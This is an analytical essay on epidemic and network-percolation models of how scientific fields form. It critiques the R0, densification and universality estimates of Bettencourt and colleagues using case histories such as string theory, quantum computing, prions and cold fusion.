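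Suppose a topic has 10 adopters and 990 susceptible people, with β = 1 per year, a two-year apprenticeship, an active period of four years, and no new arrivals or repeated contact. In the first year, about 10 people begin apprenticeships, while two or three of the original adopters stop publishing. R0 is 4, and after a slow start the number of adopters doubles about every two years. Growth slows as the susceptible pool shrinks. Once fewer than a quarter of the people are susceptible, each adopter recruits less than one replacement. The topic eventually declines, having reached about 98 percent of the 1,000 people in total.

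The early doubling time doesn't determine R0. If the apprenticeship stays at two years, each row below gives the same early growth.

| Average active period | Contact rate β per year | R0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.42 | 2.8 |
| 4 years | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| 40 years | 0.62 | 25 |

If the number of authors on a topic doubles every two years, each author could be recruiting 3 people or 25, depending on how long authors stay active. Researchers therefore need to measure active periods directly, for instance from the dates of each author's first and last papers on the topic.

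### Six fields and their estimates

Bettencourt and colleagues searched publication databases for each field and fitted the model to its cumulative number of authors.

| Field | Susceptible at start | New arrivals (Λ) | β per year | Apprenticeship | Active period | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic inflation | 930 | 7% a year | 13.41 | 5.0 years | 4.8 years | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 14 | 159 people a year | 4.45 | 4.0 years | 7 months | 2.6 |
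| Prions and scrapie | 14,262 | 469 people a year | 0.69 | 4.5 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 |
| H5N1 influenza | 9,057 | 138 people a year | 1.47 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,464 | 4% a year | 0.99 | 2.0 years | 10 years | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | 11,627 | 103% a year from 1990 | 3.78 | 2.4 years | 10 months | 3.2 |

The curves fit well, and some of the estimates make sense. Apprenticeships of 1.4 to 5 years are reasonable for graduate students and postdocs. The two purely theoretical fields, inflation and cosmic strings, have the highest contact rates, and the most experimental ones, prions and nanotubes, have the lowest. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to its being easier to learn a pencil-and-paper technique than to set up a laboratory.

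But inflation and cosmic strings were rival theories studied by similar kinds of researchers, and about 15 percent of their authors published on both. It is hard to believe that an author in one field recruited 25 times as many people as an author in the other, or stayed active for nearly five years while an author in the other stayed active for seven months.

The published margin of ±1.5 on the R0 of 64 for inflation is far too narrow, because a much larger R0 would give almost the same curve. Bettencourt, Castillo-Chávez and colleagues (2006), in *Population Modeling of the Emergence and Development of Scientific Fields*, the earlier report version of the study, also plotted each curve with β doubled, and the inflation curve changed very little. With the fitted values, adopters reach susceptible people almost as soon as those people arrive, so the field can grow only as fast as newcomers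 join. Active authors settle at 18.0 percent of the population. Doubling β doubles R0 to 128 but raises this share only to 18.3 percent.

The figures for quantum computing cannot all be right as printed. If the population grew by 103 percent a year, compounded continuously, 11,627 people in 1990 would have become about 60 billion by 2005. The article does say that growth may not last for the whole period, but its text gives rates of 40 to 50 percent for quantum computing and nanotubes, while the table gives 103 and 4 percent, respectively. The table also lists no exposed people and no adopters at the start. The equations can't produce any growth from zero, so the fitted starting values must have been fractions of a person that the table rounds down.

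The 4.5-year apprenticeship for prions applies only while adopters are rare. The estimate of ρ is 18.4, so the average apprenticeship falls to about six months once a tenth of the population is publishing. In the other five fields ρ is below 1, and Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that repeated contact may have been unimportant or that their model represents it badly. The Feynman diagram study had historical evidence that repeated contact was almost universal, so counts of authors are evidently not a reliable way to detect it.

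### New papers and new authors

The same article reports that the yearly number of new papers rises as a power of the yearly number of new authors:

new papers = C × (new authors)^a.

C is a constant for each field, and a is its productivity exponent. If a is greater than 1, years with more new authors have more papers per new author. The exponents were 1.37 for quantum computing, 1.32 for carbon nanotubes, 1.28 for inflation, 1.13 for cosmic strings, 0.87 for H5N1 influenza and 0.78 for prions. When the number of new authors doubles, papers per new author rise by 29 percent in quantum computing and fall by 14 percent in prion research. The exponent for quantum computing was 1 until the field began to gain about 1,000 authors a year, and 1.37 after that. Bettencourt and colleagues connect the change, around 1994 to 1995, with new algorithms and experiments.

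They interpret an exponent above 1 as a sign of vitality and one below 1 as a typical sign of a dying subject. But in their own data, H5N1 research has an exponent of 0.87, and they describe it as growing fast with no sign of saturation.

Team size could explain some of the difference between fields. If the number of authors per paper rises as a field grows, each paper brings in more new authors, and the number of papers per new author falls even if everyone is as productive as before. Established authors also complicate the ratio, because it includes their papers but counts only new authors. An exponent based on active authors, with each paper's credit divided among its authors, would better measure whether opportunities were shrinking.

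### Why a good fit is weak evidence of contagion

For each field, the fitting procedure could adjust up to nine numbers: the starting sizes of four groups and the parameters Λ, β, κ, γ and ρ. The researchers also chose between proportional and fixed recruitment, and in quantum computing they switched recruitment on in 1990. Carbon nanotube research took off in 1991, so data collected by 2007 gave only about 16 yearly totals for fitting these numbers. The totals are cumulative, so each one includes all the earlier ones, and they form a smoother curve than the yearly counts. A flexible model can fit such a curve closely even if its mechanism is wrong.

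An S-shaped curve doesn't require contagion. Suppose a funder announces a grant programme to 1,000 researchers who never influence one another. They take an average of two years to decide to enter the field and another two to learn it, with the same kind of random waiting times as in the SEIR model. The cumulative number who have published is then 90 after one year, 264 after two, 442 after three, 594 after four and 908 after eight. Growth speeds up and then slows down, although R0 is zero throughout. The curve looks much like that of a self-sustaining field, but recruitment would stop if the programme ended.

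Much of the growth in the published fits also comes from outside recruitment. Cosmic strings started with 14 susceptible people, so almost everyone who later joined had to come from the 159 arrivals a year. The model takes those arrivals as given and does not show whether the field's own members attracted them or universities were training more physicists. Bettencourt and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using doctoral theses and publication records to measure recruitment and active periods, and to distinguish new arrivals from people converted from an existing pool.

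The size of the susceptible pool is also unknown. Early on, a field that will stop at 5,000 authors can look the same as one that will reach 50,000, because few of the potential authors in either have been reached. This limits forecasts, which depend on when the pool runs out. The 2008 article predicted some saturation in quantum computing within 5 to 10 years and possible saturation in carbon nanotubes over about a decade. It predicted no slowdown for H5N1. Those periods have passed, and the article lists its search terms, so repeating the searches and comparing the results with the model, keeping its original parameters, would test it much better than the original fits did.

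### Spread between disciplines

The SEIR model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but a chemist is more likely to meet another chemist than to meet a computer scientist. Kiss, Broom and colleagues (2010), in *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?*, therefore modelled disciplines instead of individual authors. They used publications on kinesin, a class of proteins that move material inside cells, and let the topic spread along a network based on citations between subject categories. The model fitted the data better when it used this network.

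Kiss and colleagues estimated incubation periods of 4 to 15.5 years, much longer than the 1.4 to 5 years for individuals in the six fields. They conclude that a topic can grow very quickly and still have difficulty spreading between disciplines. A single R0 for a whole field can hide this, since a high average may come from one discipline that recruits its own students while others barely take up the topic. The result is based on research into one protein class, and citations show where authors found useful work, not necessarily where they learned to do it.

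### The reproductive number as a measure of critical mass

R0 comes closer to the original meaning of critical mass than a giant component does, because it measures whether activity leads to more activity. But it doesn't set a minimum size for growth. In the SEIR equations, a field of any starting size grows if R0 is above 1 and shrinks if R0 is below 1 and there is no outside recruitment.

Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, recommend models with random events for small systems, where fluctuations are significant. If recruitment and departure in the SEIR model happen at random, a field's chance of survival depends on how many adopters it starts with. One adopter's line of recruits dies out early with probability 1/R0, and the lines of n independent adopters all die out with probability (1/R0)^n. At an R0 of 1.2,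 a field that starts with one adopter fails 83 percent of the time. With 10 adopters this falls to 16 percent, and with 25 to 1 percent. A funder who wanted to give a field with this R0 critical mass would need to support about 25 people at the start. At an R0 of 4, three people would be enough to bring the risk below 2 percent.

R0 is the average number of people each adopter recruits when nearly everyone is susceptible. In an established field, that average is R0 multiplied by S/N, the share of the population still susceptible. People committed to rival ideas reduce this share just as vaccinated people do in an epidemic. At an R0 of 4, growth stops when three quarters of the population have taken up the topic, abandoned it or chosen a competitor. The published fits hold R0 constant over a field's whole history, so they don't show when the field became self-sustaining.

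### How the epidemic threshold differs from the percolation threshold

The two thresholds have similar mathematics. In a random network, a component keeps growing if each author leads to more than one new co-author on average. In an epidemic, the idea keeps spreading if each adopter leads to more than one new adopter. The resemblance extends to the final outcome. In a closed, randomly mixing population, R0 and the share of people s whom an idea never reaches are related by

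R0 = ln(1/s)/(1 − s),

a formula that Frozen Evolution's *The spreading of memes is governed by the same laws* applies to memes. If P is the share the idea does reach, so that s = 1 − P, this becomes

P = 1 − exp(−R0P).

The equation for the final size of an epidemic in the basic SIR model is the same as the equation for the giant component of a random network, with R0 in place of the average degree. With an R0 of 2, about 80 percent of the population is eventually infected, and with an average degree of 2, about 80 percent of the nodes are in the giant component.

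However, the epidemic and network equations describe different things. A co-authorship links two people who already publish in the field, while recruitment adds someone who did not. One paper by ten established authors can raise the average degree without recruiting anybody. People can learn a topic from a lecture, a visit or a thesis adviser who doesn't co-author their papers, and so join the field without creating a link to whoever recruited them. The network threshold also depends on how many links exist, whereas R0 depends on how long people stay and keep teaching.

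A field can therefore recruit well and stay disconnected. Suppose 200 founders each train two students, write one paper with each of them and retire, and every student later does the same. R0 is 2, so the field doubles in each generation. The average degree approaches 2, well above the threshold for random links. But each founder's academic descendants form a separate component, so no component holds more than half a percent of the authors.

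A field can also shrink while its co-authorship network stays connected. Suppose 1,000 authors form a single component and recruit an average of half a successor each, and every newcomer writes a first paper with the person who recruited them. After seven generations, fewer than 10 people are active. A network that keeps old links would by then contain nearly 2,000 authors, and its largest component would have included all of its authors throughout the decline.

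## Case histories of individual fields, from string theory to cold fusion

If a giant component marks the formation of a field, it should appear around the time separate groups begin to share concepts, and it should be absent where they never do. Testing this requires fields with well-documented histories, including at least one that failed. In their 2008 report, Bettencourt and Kaiser studied cold fusion and seven active areas of research.

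### How the researchers assembled the bibliographies

Bettencourt and colleagues collected the papers in May 2008 using SearchPlus, a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that combined several large databases of journal articles and conference papers. They had also tried Google Scholar, but its results had more omissions and misclassified records. Their article on epidemic models lists the searches for six of the fields. For cosmic inflation, they collected every paper that cited at least one of 12 landmark articles and reviews, because a keyword search would also have returned papers on price inflation. The search for prions initially returned papers about seabirds of the same name, so the researchers required a second word, such as "protein". For cosmic strings, two of the researchers who specialise in the subject inspected the results, which agreed well with an earlier citation search.

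The article doesn't cover string theory or cold fusion and gives no searches for them, although Bettencourt and Kaiser's 2015 paper refers readers to it for string theory. The missing string theory search matters because that field's bibliography looks doubtful. Its ratio of authors to papers is 2.6, compared with 0.7 for inflation and 0.9 for cosmic strings. Theorists usually write many papers in small teams, so a purely theoretical field should have about as many papers as authors, or more. The search probably picked up papers from other subjects or from large experimental teams.

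| Field | Years | Papers | Authors | Densification exponent α | Change in links per author when authors double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmic inflation | 1981–2005 | 5,135 | 3,410 | 1.38 ± 0.02 | +30% |
| String theory | 1974–2005 | 9,766 | 25,022 | 1.36 ± 0.01 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 1976–2005 | 2,443 | 2,292 | 1.21 ± 0.01 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 1967–2005 | 8,946 | 7,518 | 1.21 ± 0.01 | +16% |
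| Carbon nanotubes | 1992–2005 | 30,521 | 25,464 | 1.17 ± 0.01 | +13% |
| Prions and scrapie | 1960–2005 | 11,074 | 14,620 | 1.12 ± 0.01 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 1984–2005 | 604 | 1,281 | 1.05 ± 0.03 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 1980–2005 | 871 | 1,637 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | −1% |

### The densification exponent

The last two columns of the table come from a simple relation. Bettencourt and Kaiser found that the number of links in a field rises as a power of the number of authors:

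links = A × (authors)^α.

A is a constant for each field, and α is the densification exponent. When the number of authors doubles, the number of links grows by a factor of 2^α, so links per author grow by a factor of 2^(α − 1). For inflation, with an exponent of 1.38, links per author rise by 30 percent with each doubling. For prions, with an exponent of 1.12, they rise by only 9 percent. At an exponent of exactly 1, they stay the same.

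A field can densify in this sense even as the share of author pairs who have worked together falls. If the number of authors in cosmic inflation doubles, the field has 2.6 times as many links but about four times as many possible pairs.

Bettencourt and Kaiser associate a high exponent with shared ideas. They say that areas without common concepts or practices densify slowly, if at all, and consider an exponent above 1 necessary for a successful field, though possibly not sufficient. H5N1 influenza has an exponent barely above 1, which they attribute to the field's origin in a public health threat. The field may not yet have had concepts of its own to separate it from other influenza research.

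H5N1 research was sound science on a real virus, but its exponent is hard to distinguish from cold fusion's. The two differ by 0.06, less than twice the combined error of about 0.04. The true errors are probably larger, because the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of cumulative totals, which are far from independent. It is also unclear why Bettencourt and Kaiser's 2015 paper gives the same exponents as before for H5N1 (1.05) and carbon nanotubes (1.17), since its data are very different. It lists 86,885 H5N1 papers instead of 604, and 4,190 nanotube authors by 2011 instead of 25,464 by 2005.

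Links per author can also rise because authors have been in the field longer. Authors in these networks never lose a co-author, so those who stay active accumulate them. Suppose everyone gains one new co-author a year. In a field that adds 100 authors every year, the average author's time in the field grows in step with the number of authors, and α is 2. In a field that doubles every year, newcomers keep the average time at about one year, and α is 1. Neither field needs a unifying concept to produce its exponent. This may help explain why inflation, which gained authors at a nearly constant rate for more than 20 years, has the highest exponent, while fast-growing H5N1 research has one of the lowest. It can't be the whole explanation, because sustainability science grew exponentially or faster and still has an exponent of 1.27.

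### How far apart the authors are

Bettencourt and Kaiser also measured each network's diameter, which they define in one place as the longest of the shortest paths between pairs of authors and in another as the average path length. In most fields the diameter grew quickly at first, then levelled off at about 12 to 14 links even as thousands more authors joined.

A network's diameter grows with every new author if the authors form a chain, each linked only to the next, but stays at 2 if everyone has worked with one central person. The fields began somewhat like chains, with groups joining end to end, and later gained enough cross-links to stop the diameter from growing.

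They measure connection mainly by the largest component's share of all links, whereas most of this literature uses its share of authors. They report that the two measures behave similarly, but the share of links gives more weight to large teams and ignores people who publish alone. In the invented network of ten authors, the largest component held 40 percent of the authors and 50 percent of the links.

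### String theory and 1984

String theory describes elementary particles as vibrating strings. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that one version of it avoided a mathematical inconsistency that had put off many physicists. Work on the theory then expanded rapidly, in what physicists call the first string revolution. A second followed in 1995, when Edward Witten argued that the competing versions were aspects of a single theory.

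Bettencourt and Kaiser mark both revolutions on their charts and conclude that string theory led to a more interconnected network. But their later papers leave it unclear whether the groups joined before or after 1984. *General Critical Properties* puts the transition at 79 authors and the 2015 paper puts it at 915, although both list the same 9,766 papers and 25,022 authors. The field could easily have reached 79 authors in the decade before Green and Schwarz's result, while 915 would fit the rush that followed it. If the lower figure is right, the network probably joined up before Green and Schwarz published the result that was supposed to unite it.

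After 1984 many more people wrote papers on strings, and that growth alone would create more opportunities for components of the co-authorship network to merge. The second revolution could be a cleaner test because the field was already large by then, but the doubtful bibliography affects the evidence for both revolutions.

### Quantum computing and the algorithms of 1994–95

Quantum computing had its basic ideas well before it had a unified co-authorship network. In 1982 Richard Feynman showed how quantum systems could be used for computation, and in 1985 David Deutsch argued that a quantum computer could in principle model any physical process. In the mid-1990s, Peter Shor found an algorithm for factoring large numbers, and Lov Grover found one for searching unsorted data. Both would let a quantum computer do these tasks much faster than an ordinary computer.

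Bettencourt and Kaiser report that the field grew slightly without densifying until 1994 or 1995, and that its links per author rose afterwards. Of the four histories, this one best supports their account because it compares a field with its own past, so differences between disciplines can't explain the result. Because of this change, the exponent of 1.21 for the whole period averages over early years without densification and later years with stronger densification.

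The network changed when the algorithms appeared or later, not when the ideas were proposed in the 1980s. Groups apparently began to combine only when they had definite problems to work on, rather than a general proposal. But experimenters entered the field at around the same time, and they tend to work in larger teams than theorists do, which by itself raises the number of links per author. Bettencourt and colleagues also mention the intense funding and media attention that quantum computing and nanotechnology received.

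The same researchers date the rise in the field's productivity exponent to 1994–95, when the field was supposedly gaining about 1,000 authors a year. At that rate, it would have gained 11,000 authors from 1995 to 2005, but the network study counted only 7,518 in total by the end. Unless recruitment later fell, it can't have reached 1,000 a year before about 1999. The rise in productivity therefore doesn't confirm that the field changed in the year of the algorithms.

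### Prions and 1982

Scrapie is a fatal brain disease of sheep. For years many researchers attributed it to an unidentified "slow virus". In 1982 Stanley Prusiner proposed that the cause was an infectious protein, which he named a prion. Researchers later attributed related diseases to prions, including mad cow disease, which caused a public health crisis in Britain about a decade after his proposal.

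Bettencourt and Kaiser say that the concept of prions made the collaboration network more interconnected, but judging by their own numbers, the groups had probably already joined. They later put the transition at 60 authors, or 0.4 percent of the total by 2005. The bibliography starts in 1960, and scrapie research had probably reached 60 authors by 1982, when the prion was proposed. If so, the giant component formed while many of those authors believed that a slow virus caused the disease. A shared concept may still have brought them together, but the field later abandoned it.

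The search terms create another problem. Bettencourt and colleagues combined papers that mention prions with papers that mention scrapie, a disease of sheep. Nobody used "prion" for an infectious protein before 1982, so the earlier papers are ones that mention scrapie. Research on similar human diseases, such as kuru, enters in large numbers only after its authors adopted Prusiner's term. If specialists in animal and human diseases were already writing together in the 1970s, many of their papers would be missing, and the two groups would appear to join only in the 1980s. Repeating the search with the names of all the related diseases would show how much of the later rise is real.

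### Cold fusion and the Utah claim

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a tabletop device. Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and most failed. The claim lost nearly all its support within about a year, but a small number of researchers continued to work on it.

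Bettencourt and Kaiser included cold fusion as a case of "pathological" science. New authors arrived around the time of the Utah experiments, but links per author never rose and no giant component formed. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute this to the lack of any solid experimental or conceptual proof, which left "small, disparate, and often incommensurate efforts". In the abstract of the 2009 journal version, Bettencourt and colleagues go further, writing that pathological fields "seemingly, never undergo this transition".

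Cold fusion is a single case, so it can't support a general claim about pathological fields. If exactly one of the eight fields had stayed disconnected for reasons unrelated to its merits, the chance that it was cold fusion would be one in eight. Disconnected topics also seem to be common. In a larger sample, *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found 9 topics with little or no sign of a giant component.

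Size alone doesn't explain the contrast. H5N1 research had fewer papers and authors than cold fusion, and according to the 2015 paper, all the fields with exponents above 1 went through the transition. The way people worked may explain more. A laboratory that tried the experiment in 1989, published a negative result and returned to its usual research would add an isolated group to the network. Hundreds of such papers could leave the network fragmented even if everyone who stayed in the field was working together.

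Comparison with the random author–paper network would help to check this, but the study doesn't give the figures needed. If every cold fusion paper had two authors, each author would have written 1.06 papers on average. Few authors would have a second paper linking one team to another, so chance would produce no giant component unless a handful of authors wrote most of the extra papers. With three authors per paper, the average would be 1.6 papers and random mixing would produce a giant component, so its absence would mean that the groups had kept apart.

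Fleischmann and Pons announced their cold fusion result at a press conference before publishing it, and the prospect of valuable patents discouraged openness. Later, the subject's reputation made it hard to obtain grants or hire young researchers. Secrecy and stigma would fragment a co-authorship network whether or not the effect was real. Other scientists' judgement of cold fusion may therefore have partly caused the fragmentation, so using the network to predict that judgement would be circular.

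The bibliography may also mix two subjects. It begins in 1980, nine years before the Utah announcement, so it must contain papers on something else. Nuclear physicists use "cold fusion" for a method of making very heavy elements, and researchers working on that method would have had little reason to collaborate with electrochemists. Removing their papers might raise the largest component's share.

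Physicists proposed that cosmic strings, defects in the early universe, had seeded the formation of galaxies. This theory competed with inflation, and by 2008, as Bettencourt and colleagues note, precise measurements of the microwave background and distant supernovae favoured inflation. The co-authorship network for cosmic strings still densified and joined up like the others in the set, so its structure did not show that the theory was losing. Unlike cold fusion, cosmic string research was respectable theoretical work with a clear mathematical framework, so its network fits the view that shared methods connect people.

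### Postdocs as an explanation

Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute the similarity of the transition across fields to the circulation of postdocs, who write a growing share of papers. All eight networks cover the late twentieth century, when the postdoctoral system was already standard.

Bettencourt and Kaiser use the same mechanism to explain why exponents differ. Postdoctoral posts last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics and astronomy, so biomedical researchers move less often, which might account for the lower exponents for prions and H5N1. Bettencourt and Kaiser say the physics exponents are higher by as much as a quarter to a third. The largest gap, between inflation and H5N1, is 31 percent, but the gap between cosmic strings and prions is only 8 percent.

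The comparison doesn't work even where the percentages match. If posts last a third longer, authors move a quarter less often. If they then have a quarter fewer outside co-authors whatever the size of the field, the constant A falls but α stays the same. α would fall only if the effect of slower movement became stronger as the field grew, and Bettencourt and Kaiser give no reason why it should.

Postdocs can't be the whole cause either, since quantum computing had them before 1994 and didn't densify. Perhaps researchers who move need a shared problem before they will write with both old and new colleagues. That would combine the two explanations, but no one has tested it directly. The researchers recorded authors' affiliations where they were available, so they could have checked how many of the papers that merged large components had an author who had recently moved. If nearly all of them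 did, and such mergers became more frequent as the number of postdocs rose but not after new ideas appeared, the case for conceptual unification would be much weaker.

### A tree before a web

Yearly snapshots can hide how components merge. Lee and colleagues followed research on complex networks month by month from the field's beginning. The field uses common mathematical tools to study systems such as the internet and social contacts. They collected papers that cited at least one of five early works (two pioneering papers and three reviews), which gave them 5,008 papers by 6,816 authors from June 1998 to December 2008.

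At first the field consisted of small, separate components. A giant component began to form in about 2001, around the time of the first international conference on the subject. For several years it grew like a tree, with groups forming branches that had almost no links to one another. From 2006 new links between branches turned the tree into a web, and the average distance between authors settled at about 7. This average is compatible with the diameters of 12 to 14 in the earlier study if those refer to the longest paths.

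During the tree stage, a single paper could change the network's structure. In December 2003, a paper with four authors joined a sizeable component to the largest one. A few months later, two papers by members of COSIN, a European project, linked distant branches and produced the first large loop. In a tree, most pairs of groups are connected by only one route, so removing one collaboration can cut off a branch. A field may therefore have a giant component years before it can lose a collaboration without splitting.

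The tree stage arose because scientists mostly choose partners who are already close to them in the network. Among new links between authors already in the network, 47 percent joined people who shared a co-author, compared with 1.5 percent if the links had been random. Only 2.8 percent of all new links merged components. Lee and colleagues simulated this behavior with a model in which new three-person groups appeared, newcomers joined existing groups, and most other links connected people who shared a co-author. The simulated network went through the same stages. When they weakened the preference for close partners, the tree stage disappeared and the network became tangled almost at once.

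The simulation contains no concepts or discoveries, so it shows that ordinary collaboration habits can produce the sequence of stages without them. The sequence by itself is therefore not evidence that groups had come to share ideas. The study also can't reveal a community that formed before its founding ideas, because it included only papers that cited the founding works.

Lee and colleagues say that two topics in theoretical high-energy physics, the AdS/CFT correspondence and the Randall–Sundrum model, developed in a similar way, but they give no measurements for either. The first is a proposed equivalence between theories with and without gravity, and the second adds an extra dimension to space.

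Their treatment of old links addresses a weakness of the eight-field study. Each month they removed links between co-authors who had not published together in the previous two years, about the length of a postdoctoral contract. The largest component of the complex networks field survived, with 1,195 members at the end of 2008, or 18 percent of everyone who had ever published in the field, but only 272 of the 727 people who had belonged to it two years earlier were still members.

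Two older topics, fractal surface growth and self-organised criticality, had passed their peak in the 1990s. They still attracted new authors and produced a steady number of papers, but the largest component of recent links held less than 1 percent of all their authors. This share is low partly because the total includes people who left long ago. But after 20 years of steady output, recent authors might still be a tenth of everyone who had ever published, and the largest component would hold that whole tenth if they were all connected. Counting only recent links thus showed a loss of connection that neither the number of papers nor a network that keeps old links would have shown, though two declining topics are too few to establish a general rule.

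### Sustainability science

All of these fields have fairly narrow subjects. In *Evolution and structure of sustainability science*, Bettencourt and Kaur (2011) applied the measure to a much broader field, sustainability science, which studies how natural and social systems interact and how people can meet present needs without ruining later generations' prospects. It draws on ecology, engineering, social science and policy research, so it was reasonable to ask whether it was a field or only a label that researchers in many disciplines had adopted.

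The sustainability science bibliography has 20,455 papers and 36,984 authors from 1974 to 2009. Bettencourt and Kaur found that the field grew explosively from the late 1980s, when its foundational publications appeared, but that a giant component formed only in recent years. A Southern Fried Science blog post about the study, *the birth of sustainability science*, dates the unification to 2000. The groups therefore joined roughly a decade after the ideas that attracted them appeared, whereas in prion research they probably joined before the idea.

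The delay is plausible for a subject that spans many disciplines, because its researchers need time to learn one another's methods. In *What kind of a science is sustainability science?*, a commentary published with the study, Kates accepts the study as confirmation that the field is emerging. But larger teams or more papers per author could also have connected the network, so the date of the transition should be compared with the date that random mixing would predict.

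Bettencourt and Kaiser put the transition in sustainability science at about 5,000 authors. By then the field had been growing rapidly for years, which is discouraging for a funder looking for an early sign. The result did show that people from different disciplines were working together, which the growth figures could not. Bettencourt said in a statement carried by Oak Ridge National Laboratory that the field now had a legitimate scientific practice, but that nobody knew whether it would solve the problems it had set out to address.

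## Scaling analysis and the claim that all fields pass the same transition

The co-authorship networks in these case histories joined up at very different sizes and average degrees, so it is hard to tell whether the fields went through one process or several. In 2015 Bettencourt and Kaiser compared nine fields, ranging from cosmic strings (about 2,300 authors) to nanotechnology (about 334,000), and argued for a single process, concluding that all nine approached the transition in the same way.

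The argument uses the idea of universality from physics. Iron loses its magnetism above a critical temperature, and water and its vapour become indistinguishable above a critical temperature and pressure. Critical temperatures differ between substances, but close to them, quantities such as the difference in density between liquid and vapour often follow power laws with the same exponent in very different substances. Substances that share these critical exponents belong to the same universality class. Shared exponents among scientific fields would suggest that groups of researchers join up by a common mechanism, whatever they study.

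### Measuring the distance from the transition

Bettencourt and Kaiser describe how far a field is from its transition by

τ = (average degree / critical degree) − 1.

The measured critical degree for quantum computing is 2.85, so an average degree of 3.14 gives a τ of 0.1 and an average degree of 2.57 gives −0.1. Nobody can calculate τ for a field that has not yet joined up, because its critical degree is still unknown.

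They then follow two quantities as τ changes. P is the largest component's share of all authors. S, the susceptibility, is the sum of the squared sizes of all the other components, divided by the number of authors. In the invented network of ten authors, the components had 4, 3, 2 and 1 members, so P was 0.4 and S was (9 + 4 + 1)/10 = 1.4. After Dora and Eli's paper, the components had 7, 2 and 1 members, so P rose to 0.7 and S dropped to 0.5. As a field grows, S rises because small groups merge into medium-sized ones, then falls as the largest component absorbs them. Researchers often locate a transition by finding the peak of S.

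In an infinite network, P would be zero until the transition and then grow in proportion to τ^β. Doubling τ doubles P if β is 1, as in a random network, but τ must quadruple for P to double if β is 0.5. S would become infinite at the transition and shrink in proportion to |τ|^(−γ) on either side of it. The correlation length, roughly the size of the biggest components apart from the largest one, is proportional to |τ|^(−ν).

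### Putting fields of different sizes on one curve

Real fields are too small to show these laws directly. The transition blurs, as it does in small random networks, so the sharp corner in P becomes a gentle bend and the infinite peak in S becomes a low hump.

Finite-size scaling can correct for this because the blurring follows a power law. At the transition, P shrinks with the number of authors N as N^(−β/ν), and S grows as N^(γ/ν). The range of τ over which the transition occurs narrows as N^(−1/ν). Dividing P by N^(−β/ν) and plotting the result against τ × N^(1/ν) should therefore put networks in the same universality class on one curve, whatever their size.

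In random networks, for example, β is 1 and ν is 3. N^(1/3) is 10 for a network of a thousand nodes and 100 for a network of a million, so a τ of 0.1 in the small network corresponds to a τ of 0.01 in the large one. At those two points, P should be ten times as high in the small network, and rescaling makes the points coincide. Radicchi and Fortunato (2009) explain the method in *Explosive percolation* and use it to recover the known exponents of random networks.

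Researchers can repeat a simulation many times, but a scientific field develops only once. In *Scaling of percolation transitions on Erdös-Rényi networks under centrality-based attacks*, Almeira, Billoni and Perotti (2019) broke up random networks by removing nodes in various orders, and for most of the orders they averaged the results from 20,000 networks. A simulation can also hold N fixed, whereas a field grows as it approaches the transition, so N and τ change together.

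### The fit to nine fields

Bettencourt and Kaiser began with the values of P and S at each field's transition and plotted them against the number of authors at that point, the critical size. Straight lines through the nine points, on logarithmic scales, gave

P = 1.21 × N^(−0.46) and S = 1.69 × N^(0.19).

The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.22 to 0.69 for β/ν and 0.12 to 0.25 for γ/ν. Fitting the way P and S change with τ gave ν = 1.125 ± 0.10, β = 0.50 ± 0.03 and γ = 0.13 ± 0.02. For quantum computing, these formulas give a largest component with 11 percent of the authors at the transition and 18 percent once the average degree is a tenth higher.

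Bettencourt and Kaiser again estimated each critical degree from the densification relation, now including the factor of 2 that their earlier formula lacked. For quantum computing, links grow as 0.38 × N^1.22 and the critical size is 171 authors, so the estimate is 2 × 0.38 × 171^0.22, or about 2.4. The measured value is 2.85. The estimate is too high for five of the nine fields in their table, although they still say that the relation tends to underestimate the degree in small networks. The largest error is for scrapie and prions, where the estimate is 5.01 and the measured value is 2.03.

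These errors matter because τ is also written in terms of size alone, as (N/critical size)^(α − 1) − 1, where α is the densification exponent. By this formula, inflation reaches a τ of 0.1 when it has grown by 29 percent since the transition. H5N1 influenza, whose α is only 1.05, has to grow almost sevenfold to reach the same τ. If its α were 1.02, which is within the published error, it would have to grow more than a hundredfold. It is therefore hard to tell where the critical region ends in a field that densifies so slowly.

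The transition in H5N1 research is doubtful as well. Bettencourt and Kaiser put it at 18 authors, with an average degree of 3.67. Three papers by five authors each and one by three, with no authors in common, would produce exactly these figures. The largest component would hold 28 percent of the authors and S would be 3.3, while the fitted lines give 32 percent and 2.9. The reported transition could therefore be four papers by teams that had never worked together.

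From the exponents, Bettencourt and Kaiser calculated an effective dimension. In physics the dimension d is 1 for a chain, 2 for a sheet and 3 for a block, and in many systems it obeys the hyperscaling relation

d × ν = γ + 2β.

Their values give d = 1.00 ± 0.08. They infer that a field at its transition consists of dense groups arranged "like blobs on a line", each weakly tied to the next. Most people within a group have written together, but authors in distant groups are connected only through the groups between them.

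They call the evidence for universality suggestive and say that most fields show only limited and noisy scaling near the transition.

### Changes between the versions

Bettencourt and Kaiser's earlier draft on seven fields, which its references suggest dates from about 2011, provides a check on how reliable the numbers are. Both versions list the same numbers of papers and authors for those fields, but they place several of the transitions at different points.

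| Field | Critical size, draft | Critical size, 2015 | Critical degree, draft | Critical degree, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapie and prions | 60 | 61 | 2.86 | 2.03 |
| String theory | 79 | 915 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
| Cosmic inflation | 121 | 114 | 1.59 | 1.65 |
| Quantum computing | 171 | 171 | 2.20 | 2.85 |
| Cosmic strings | 178 | 228 | 1.67 | 2.16 |
| Sustainability science | 5,054 | 6,285 | 2.98 | 3.05 |
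| Nanotechnology | 5,605 | 1,460 | 3.97 | 3.72 |

Between the two versions, the critical size for string theory rose by a factor of nearly 12, and that for nanotechnology fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. Neither version explains these changes or gives a rule for choosing the critical size. In a small network P and S move in jumps, so there may be several plausible places to put the transition. Choosing among them by eye can easily produce a better-looking line than the data justify.

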